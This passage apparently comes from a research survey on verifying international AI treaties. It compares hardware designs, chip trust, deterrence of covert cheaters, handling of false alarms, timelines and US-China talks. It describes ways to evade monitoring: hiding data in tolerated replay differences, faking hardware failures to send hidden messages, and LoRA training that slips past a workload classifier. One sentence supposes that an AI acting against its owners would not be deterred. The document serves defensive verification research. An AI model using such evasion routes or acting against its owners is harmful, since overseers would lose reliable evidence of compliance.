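| Chip maker | Won't approve firmware that skips the logging | Makes the guarantee processor as agreed, under joint oversight | Only for the on-chip layer, and less if it discloses the design | Only for the route that uses confidential computing | Only a side's own chip makers |
| Device software | Logging firmware | Open-source firmware that several states sign | Software that both sides have vetted | Code that both sides have reviewed | Only software that a side wrote itself or can prove correct |
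| Inspectors' physical access | To random chips | To random devices and to factories | To samples of chips, taps and sensors | To all relevant hardware, followed by constant monitoring | Constant watch on the building and cables, spot checks on optical parts |
| Place where checks run | Computers that both sides trust | Inside the sealed case | Inside the chip or in small shared clusters | A neutral data center | A sealed room at the prover's site, on each side's own computers |
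| Cryptography | Hashes, and training records that nobody can forge | Signatures, and secret keys in the case | Signatures and keys in the chips, for the on-chip layer | Hashes, plus keys in the chips on one route | Hashes; keys in hardware are never the only defense |
| Human sources | None | Intelligence agencies, as a backup | Three of the six layers | A supplement to technical checks | None besides guards and inspectors |
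| Chip count | Complete | Nearly complete, including chips without a case | Good enough to reveal a large diversion | Declarations, which satellites and spies check | Left to a separate system |

All five designs need inspectors and some count of the chips, and better hardware doesn't remove either need. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* lists three conditions under which states could do without a chip register: the sealed cases are impossible to open, the devices block every violation, and nobody is worried about chips without a case. The report describes meeting all three as very unlikely when states first rely on the technology.

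Cankaya omits the count. A reader of the draft objects that a government could build data centers the verifier doesn't know about. The reply accepts that this is a very important problem and suggests that its solutions are more political than technical.

### Can rivals trust the same chip?

Petrie and colleagues think the parties can trust a chip if it is a small guarantee processor with a public design. Engineers from every state could read the design and, as Petrie and Aarne suggest, compare it with scans of randomly chosen chips.

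A public design can still contain a subtle, deliberate weakness. People have suspected the US National Security Agency of planting such weaknesses in two encryption standards, DES and Dual_EC_DRBG. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* therefore suggests that rival states design the most sensitive parts together and justify each choice, so that a choice without a good reason would stand out. International staff would watch the factories, and someone other than the manufacturer would test the processors. Engineers would also examine about one in 1,000 finished devices in detail.

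If a cheater slipped in 1,000 altered devices, that sample would include at least one about 63% of the time. With ten altered devices, the chance falls to about 1%. According to the report, one compromised device may be enough to smuggle out a powerful model, so sampling is much better for enforcing a limit on large training runs than for protecting secrets.

This approach requires a long joint project and permanent oversight of factories. The physical case is also harder to vouch for than the processor, because engineers can't prove a physical defense correct the way they can prove some software correct. One hardware expert told Baker and colleagues that researchers had broken every dedicated security module they had obtained. Petrie and colleagues wrote in their 2024 report that they were unsure how much security they could achieve.

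The idea would fail if a state could hide a flaw that rival auditors couldn't find, even with the full design and a free choice of which chips to inspect. Governments could test this by having one team plant flaws and another look for them.

Cankaya expects people searching for sabotaged circuits to fail. Researchers have sabotaged circuits by changing only the dopants, the trace elements that control how silicon conducts. Such a circuit has no extra parts and the correct layout, so even an electron microscope would be very unlikely to reveal the change. By Cankaya's account, nuclear arms control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and failed with anything beyond extremely simple chips.

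Cankaya wants the field to put very little effort into shared chips and to rely instead on each side's own computers, which check each other, and on simple optical parts that both sides can inspect. Some of the equipment also needs random numbers, which either side could rig. To prevent this, Cankaya and colleagues have each side's device commit to a number before seeing the other's, and the equipment combines the two.

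This arrangement relies less on the chip and more on the building's security. Guards and sensors must ensure that data leaves only through the monitored cables. The verifier's computers also handle the prover's secrets, and Cankaya warns that leaking even a few bits from the checking room could matter. Each side also needs processors it can trust. Cankaya counts a chip as trusted only if the side relying on it made it domestically, so a state without a chip industry would have to depend on an ally.

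A test team would refute Cankaya's approach if it ran undeclared work on the monitored servers and got the results out. Cankaya and colleagues have already identified one possible way to do this. If the checkers tolerate small differences instead of demanding an exact replay, a fully used data center with 200,000 GPUs could hide about 40 megabits per second in its answers, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in under three days. Trustworthy optical parts would therefore not be enough without exact replay.

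### Simple devices and shared rooms

Harack and colleagues share Cankaya's pessimism about advanced chips, because nobody knows how to prove that two such chips are identical, so taking a few apart doesn't verify the others. But engineers can reliably image a chip with a single layer and large features, and rivals could make simple chips together in older factories. Harack and colleagues would use devices of this kind to record network traffic.

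Simple chips are slower, and Harack and colleagues expect the slowdown to be among the worst in the networking equipment that links AI chips. This is a problem for a network tap, which has to keep up with the traffic on the cable. Their approach would fail if simple chips couldn't keep up, or if someone could sabotage the dopants in a simple chip without the imaging showing it. Joint production would help guard against sabotage, since each side would watch the chips being made.

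In Baker and colleagues' design for shared clusters, the verifier supplies and guards the computers. The prover controls the room around them, blocks radio signals, watches the operators' screens and searches people as they leave. The verifier can trust the computers because they are its own, while the prover relies on its control of the room to keep its secrets from getting out. The parties therefore don't need a shared chip, but a bribed operator could still carry secrets out. A demonstrated leak would count against the design, though Baker and colleagues point out that a prover already runs that risk in its own data centers.

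Similarly, the FlexHEG report *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests that if two blocs couldn't agree on a guarantee processor, every device could contain one from each bloc and lock if their outputs differed. Security might then add 10% to the cost of an AI chip instead of 5%. Both blocs would still need to trust the case protecting the part that compares the outputs. The report suggests nesting one bloc's case inside the other's.

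*Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) surveys the ways to check a chip from design to manufacture and finds that no single technique protects it well enough. Cankaya and colleagues cite this finding as a reason to avoid shared chips. The survey itself recommends combining techniques, using the strongest checks on the most critical chips, and having neutral organizations do the checking.

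In the nuclear case, nobody found a method in thirty years, but that doesn't prove none exists. There are few examples. *International Security Applications* presents OpenTitan, an open-source security chip, as a promising model, while *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* cites it as limited precedent for a fast processor that rivals could both trust.

For large data centers that guards can surround, Cankaya's approach looks better because it doesn't depend on solving the problem of the shared chip. It is much less useful for chips scattered over many small sites, where constant guarding would be impractical, and it can't make a chip refuse forbidden work after a state expels the inspectors. Those two cases probably do require a device that both sides trust.

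### How independent the six layers are

Baker and colleagues claim that their six layers are largely independent and that each could verify compliance by itself once states had fully built it. They think states could probably get around the three hardware layers until research makes substantial progress. They are confident in the finished versions because they have sketched a plausible answer to every problem they identified, but nobody has tested most of those answers.

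Even if all three hardware layers were finished, they would share a weakness against hidden data centers. Baker and colleagues give each layer its own way of dealing with undeclared chips: locks built into the chips, tamper-proof servers that block forbidden work, and tracking chips from the factory to their destruction. For new chips these are separate obstacles, since a lock works even if tracking has failed. But older chips have no locks, and someone has to find them before adding locks or tracking them. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that locking depends on first finding the chip factories and perhaps older clusters, probably with human sources and satellite images, and for that reason they call locking only partly redundant.

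Suppose a state has a 40% chance of hiding a cluster of older chips from that search. The three hardware layers together then have at most a 60% chance of detecting the cluster, however good each one is. If the layers were independent and each had a 60% chance of detecting it, their combined chance would be about 94%.

The three hardware layers work more like a single layer against a hidden cluster of older chips, and the search that layer depends on probably uses some of the same human sources as the other three layers. Baker and colleagues say a system is about as strong as its weakest subgoal, which would make this overlap matter more than the redundancy elsewhere. Their claim holds up better for declared data centers, where a chip's log, a copy of its traffic and a reading of its power use come from different equipment.

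The other designs promise less independence, and each has at least one part that much of the rest relies on.

| Design | Shared dependency | What happens if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Shavit | The list of chips | Random inspections never reach the missing ones |
| Petrie and colleagues (FlexHEG) | The sealed case | The device can neither report honestly nor block forbidden work |
| Harack and colleagues | The neutral data center | Both routes lose the place where they test secret data |
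| Cankaya | The guarded boundary around the servers | Data can bypass the taps, so the record is incomplete |
| Scher and colleagues (MIRI treaty) | The limits on research | Small permitted or hidden clusters become more dangerous |
| AI 2040 (Plan A) | The declared projects' lead | Missing chips matter much more |

Harack and colleagues describe two routes that fingerprint the prover's data separately but send it to the same kind of neutral site. An attacker who controlled that site could falsify either result, so the second route adds less protection than it seems to. Building several sites would help only if the same attack didn't work on all of them.

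### Deterring a cheater who has to stay hidden

Cankaya argues that a verification system doesn't have to be perfect, because a state that breaks an agreement in secret wants to go on looking innocent. The argument comes from the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell, who call such a cheater a *covert adversary*. Checks deter a covert adversary when:

chance of detection × cost of exposure > expected gain from cheating

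If a state would lose five times as much from exposure as it hopes to gain by cheating, any chance of detection above 20% is enough to deter it. An open attacker can keep trying after each failure, but a covert one must avoid being exposed even once. If each attempt carries an independent 1% risk of exposure, a hundred attempts carry a 63% risk. The verifier can also combine several imperfect checks until cheating is no longer worthwhile.

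Cankaya concedes that a state could practice on a copy of the system and attack the real one only with a method that works reliably, which would make the real attempts much less risky than the practice ones. The argument also doesn't apply to a state that expects a decisive advantage and doesn't mind exposure. Shavit's protocol has the same limit. A reader of the draft adds that an AI system acting against its owners might not be deterred, since it may not care what happens after it is discovered.

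The formula also assumes that others will treat a detected anomaly as cheating. If a check catches half of all violations but the cheater can convincingly blame a malfunction four times out of five, the chance that a violation is both caught and treated as cheating is only 10%.

### A fault or a violation

Malfunctions are common enough that a prover could believably use them as an excuse. Using failure rates from Meta's training of Llama 3, Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a data center with 200,000 GPUs would have about 96 unexpected hardware failures a day. A prover could also send hidden messages by faking failures, cutting answers short at chosen points. If it kept to the normal failure rate, it could send only about a kilobit a day this way. The verifier could look for suspicious failure rates, or the monitoring equipment could add fake failures to obscure the message.

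Screening software would raise more false alarms. Cankaya expects the system to screen millions of jobs a day, and if the software wrongly flagged one job in 10,000, each million jobs would produce 100 false alarms. Readers of the draft object that the verifier would get used to dismissing these alarms and a cheater could hide among them. This objection is strongest for bans on certain uses of a model, since deciding whether a use is forbidden takes judgment. Whether a model is on an approved list has a definite answer, so it would be harder for a cheater to explain away a mismatch.

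Cankaya proposes testing the system beforehand, learning what its usual false alarms look like, and agreeing on a procedure that reveals more and more data until both sides know whether the cause is a fault or a violation. The draft cites the mistaken belief that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction as a warning against escalating on ambiguous evidence.

Baker and colleagues describe more specific stages, in which the verifier could ask for clarification, investigate a particular point, demand more intrusive checks in a narrow area, have some clusters paused, and then impose partial penalties. Each step is more disruptive for the prover, so a false alarm can be resolved at the first or second with little disruption. But a slow procedure gives a cheater time. Ten thousand H100s can reach the MIRI treaty's limit in three days, so under that treaty a pause might have to come before the investigation.

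Harack and colleagues raise the option of automating routine checks and using human judges only when the signals are ambiguous. People may be better than software at recognizing an innocent explanation, but they could remember the secrets they saw. A FlexHEG, by contrast, can act before anyone has judged the evidence. A false alarm from its break-in sensors could mean the owner loses an expensive AI chip, but it wouldn't necessarily cause a diplomatic crisis.

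Confirming a violation may not reveal who ordered it. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring cloud companies and governments to report violations by others, since they should notice such violations before a foreign verifier does. Failure to report would then suggest involvement. This works less well against a government that controls its companies, because the government could report one of them and let that company take the blame.

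The designs are stricter about missing evidence than about evidence that doesn't match. Shavit treats an unexplained hash as a sign of guilt, and in Cankaya's audit a prover that can't supply the recorded data fails outright. Baker and colleagues suggest that an agreement could make refusing to cooperate itself a violation. The verifier then doesn't have to prove what the prover was hiding, but a disk failure could put an honest prover in breach.

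An allowance for lost records would protect honest operators, but a cheater could use it too. If a state with 100,000 H100s were allowed to leave 0.1% of its computation over 90 days unexplained, it could hide about 3×10^23 FLOP. That is below the level at which the MIRI treaty bans training, but 30 times the level at which it requires approval.

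## What could be used now and how long the rest would take

Much of the equipment in these designs doesn't exist yet or exists only as a prototype. Estimates of how soon states could use it range from weeks to most of a decade.

### How soon each design could work

Baker and colleagues think whistleblower programs, interviews and intelligence work could start soon. They expect a determined state to get around the chip features, network taps and sensors until researchers have solved a list of problems.

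Harack and colleagues are more hopeful about hardware. They find that states could verify many agreements without speculative advances in technology, and some with hardware that already exists. Verifying rules on what data centers compute would require major investment in new equipment, but could become possible within a few years if governments make a serious effort.

Cankaya and colleagues aim for a system that states could deploy in weeks or months using existing parts. They say a demonstration version of their Secure Gateway Device, which combines taps with an active warden, would cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months, and the parts would add comparatively little. A version fit for a treaty would take longer because fixed-circuit wardens don't exist yet and taps for copper cables are at least a year away.

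The MIRI treaty needs the least new technology at the start because inspectors would guard the chips and owners would switch off any that the inspectors couldn't monitor. Plan A's schedule is tight. In its scenario, the two governments have at most about a year after the deal to become confident that nobody can steal model weights.

Some of these estimates conflict less than they seem to, because they cover different periods. Harack and colleagues count from the day governments begin a serious effort. Cankaya's estimate of weeks or months covers only deployment, not the time needed to finish the design and test it against attackers. Both estimates would be right if a government spent three years on development and then three months installing the result.

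### A feasibility scale for hardware

In April 2026, Ansari rated 20 hardware mechanisms on a four-point scale. A mechanism is "currently deployable" if a product or working prototype exists, and "near-term" if it needs engineering but no basic research. It "requires R&D" if it is plausible but nobody has a working prototype, and it is "speculative" if it is only an idea. The table gives the ratings for the five mechanisms that monitor how people use chips.

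| Mechanism | Rating | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud companies' billing and usage records | Currently deployable | Each company sees only its own customers |
| Software that recognizes AI training | Currently deployable with cooperative companies, near-term against evasion | Nobody had systematically tested it on disguised training |
| Identity checks on cloud customers | Near-term | Customers can split their work among several companies |
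| Power monitoring | Currently deployable for rough detection, near-term for identifying AI | Climate simulations and other heavy computing look similar |
| Counting operations on the chip | Requires R&D | No working prototype |

The methods that are ready depend on the cooperation of the company being checked, so they suit a government regulating its own industry. The mechanisms a treaty needs most, such as on-chip meters and cryptographic proof of training, are the least mature, which Ansari calls a structural mismatch.

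Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip meters would take 18 months to 4 years to develop and another 4 years to become common enough. If chipmakers started at the end of 2026, the meters would be common enough between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Petrie and Aarne give a similar range for the FlexHEG, 3.7 to 7.9 years, but Aarne worked on both estimates, so the second adds little independent support.

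Ansari also notes that hardware rules are practical while a few companies make all the advanced chips, and warns that this period could end at about the time the meters became widespread. An agreement would then need the cooperation of many more manufacturers.

The ratings come from published research rather than new tests, and Ansari chose the more cautious rating where sources disagreed. The scale is therefore probably more reliable about what is missing than about what is ready. A method can count as deployable because cloud companies already use it for billing, even if a state could easily fool it.

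A government that had to begin within a few months would therefore rely mostly on people and simple equipment. It could register and inspect chips, film them, switch some off, and install software that limits the traffic between them. Together with intelligence work, these measures might be enough to check a halt at large, declared data centers, but they would not show which model a running data center was using.

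### The research that has to come first

Baker and colleagues' research agenda covers problems in all three hardware layers. The table lists the main ones with the closest results so far.

| Problem | Closest results by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Making a chip's keys and software secure against a state | Commercial security features, which have many known flaws |
| Catching forbidden weights or data that the prover has labeled as something else | A proposal for frozen models with small inputs |
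| Confirming from recorded traffic that a cluster did only its declared work | Amodo Design's pilot, which has no published error rates |
| Exposing training records forged to pass a check | Exact replay of inference on Nvidia chips, but not yet of training |
| Measuring how much work chips did from outside | Kimpson's test on one H200, which detects undeclared work but doesn't measure it |
| Building small shared clusters that both sides can trust | Designs on paper |
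| Checking work that isn't AI | Suggestions for handling each type of program separately |

Forged training records look like the most urgent of these problems. The tap and sensor layers both check their evidence against the declared work, so a convincing forgery could defeat them even if every device worked perfectly. Better chip security could make the original records harder to fake, but otherwise would not help much.

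*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* gives more specific targets for a narrower task, which is making sure that chips declared for inference aren't helping to train a model. The post lists three measures, at least one of which would have to work:

- The chips prove what they did with more than 95% of their computation, or an equivalent test accounts for their memory.
- The verifier has the chips' memory wiped every few minutes, so that a hidden training run keeps losing its progress.
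- The verifier re-runs outputs so strictly that less than 0.01% of their capacity is left for hidden messages.

The post's author knew of no prototype that had reached any of these levels.

### Prototypes and attacks on them

Besides its pilot, Amodo Design has projects on packet hashing, power analysis, tap design and memory wipes. The pilot uses the tolerance test from *DiFR*, so its results will be better evidence for commercial rules than for a treaty between rivals. Lucid Computing's project should reveal more about attacks, because an outside team will try to defeat the system and publish the methods that work.

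Monitoring software that classifies jobs using the readings Nvidia's chips report about themselves has already been tested against attackers, in a study discussed in the forum post *Whitebox evasion is the baseline for GPU workload*. When the attackers knew exactly how the classifier worked and used LoRA, a light form of training, it detected only 43% of the jobs. It detected 88% of jobs that fully retrained a model.

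The study treats this as a disaster scenario, comparable to a developer infiltrating the regulator and stealing its software. The post objects that two rival states would both insist on inspecting the classifier, so a cheater would always know how it works. This objection is strong, so although Ansari cites 95% accuracy for similar software in cooperative data centers, the 43% is more relevant to a treaty. If each attempt had an independent 43% chance of detection, the chance of detecting at least one of five attempts would be 94%, but a disguise that works once will probably work again.

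These are all laboratory results, and a state could do much more than a laboratory team. It could bribe the staff of a device's manufacturer, tamper with parts before delivery, or spend years practicing on copies. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a forum version of Cankaya's design, assumes that both sides are states with the best hacking capabilities in the world. The design in Cankaya's working draft isn't ready to be tested against such an opponent. Cankaya asks readers to look for weaknesses in the written design before anyone attacks a physical version.

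None of the tests described here involved an intelligence service trying to break a device. A service that succeeded would have good reason to keep its method secret for later use. Governments could get better evidence by having their own intelligence services attack the equipment before relying on it, although each government would be tempted to withhold its best methods from the other.

The field is still small. Cankaya reports in *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* that the first workshop on verifying AI treaties brought together about 40 people. In May 2026, more than 100 researchers and engineers attended a workshop on the broader question of how outsiders can get trustworthy evidence about AI systems, according to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026). Amodo Design says builders of verification tools need companies and governments to tell them which claims to verify first,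 since some tools work for only one kind of claim.

### An alert channel between the United States and China

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta asked the US government for tools to slow AI down if necessary (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). The two governments have since agreed to something much more modest.

On September 20, 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. The Chinese state news agency Xinhua mentioned only talks about issues "relating to AI" (Sedensky 2026, *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*). Within a week, after a summit in Washington, both governments announced a channel for reporting incidents and a regular dialogue on AI. The White House called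 it a dialogue on "Super Intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI in general, while it was described as an AI dialogue in the Chinese text (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). The summit ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy 2026, *Before the first AI crisis*).

In November Bessent said the two countries also expected to share methods for testing advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that neither government had publicly explained who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

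Trump and Xi Jinping then met in Shenzhen on November 19. Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on AI security risks and keep AI under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Trump told the wider meeting there that the United States opposed global regulation of AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

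Bessent said afterwards that the two leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in all military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This promise would be especially hard to check. Harack and colleagues expect only "limited" verification of rules on AI-enabled weapons, even after five years of serious work.

Notification doesn't amount to verification, because the state that had the incident decides whether to report it. Silence could mean that nothing happened or that the state is hiding something. The UN's brief on frontier AI makes the same point about companies, whose reports on their own systems don't remove the need for outside checks. An alert gives the other state information it might not otherwise have, but no evidence on any of the four subgoals.

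The channel could still become useful for verification. Every design needs a way to ask about a suspicious result before treating it as cheating, and the two governments could use the same channel and officials to do so. IAPS's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* proposes a structure closer to what this would require, with joint reviews after an incident and working groups that include technical officials and company representatives.

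### Preparing for a stronger agreement

Researchers in the United States and China want governments to go further. IFP, a Washington think tank, recommends that the United States use the new dialogue to prepare verification measures with China. It also wants countries with national AI institutes to build the technical skills together.

In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, an article published by Tsinghua University's security research center, Dong argues for tamper-evident records of which model someone ran, what tools it used and what it did. Cryptography could then prove facts about those records to outsiders without revealing the model's weights or data. The proposal resembles the evidence on individual workloads that Cankaya wants, although it concerns the safety of AI products more than treaty compliance. It shows that at least some Chinese experts accept the principle of outside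 checks, but not that their government would allow foreign devices in its data centers.

On November 24, 2026, researchers from the United States, China and Europe published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026). The paper first turns broad goals into specific claims that someone can check. It then describes three complementary approaches: oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification. Inspections and interviews would fit the first, zero-knowledge proofs the second, and network taps or secure chips the third.

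Shih and colleagues say the mechanisms vary in maturity, and that finding practical arrangements both countries accept will take more research, more testing and talks with officials and industry. They also discuss how to do the research in a way both sides trust. A tap that only American engineers had tested might not convince China, however well it performed.

Panda (2026), in *Trust, but P(verify)*, draws on the history of nuclear verification to argue that the technical work should start even if an agreement seems unlikely. Panda proposes an exchange between verification experts and warns against planning for the worst case. Most of the designs assume the worst case, a state that will spend almost anything to cheat. That is reasonable for a ban on superintelligence, but a first agreement could cover something states would gain less by cheating on, such as whether each side ran the safety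 tests it reported. Simpler equipment might be enough to verify that, and the two countries would gain experience with it.

Amodo Design cites a nuclear precedent, the 1988 Joint Verification Experiment, in which American and Soviet scientists measured explosions at each other's test sites. In an AI equivalent, each country could host a rack of ordinary chips, and engineers from the other country would try to run a hidden job on it without being caught.
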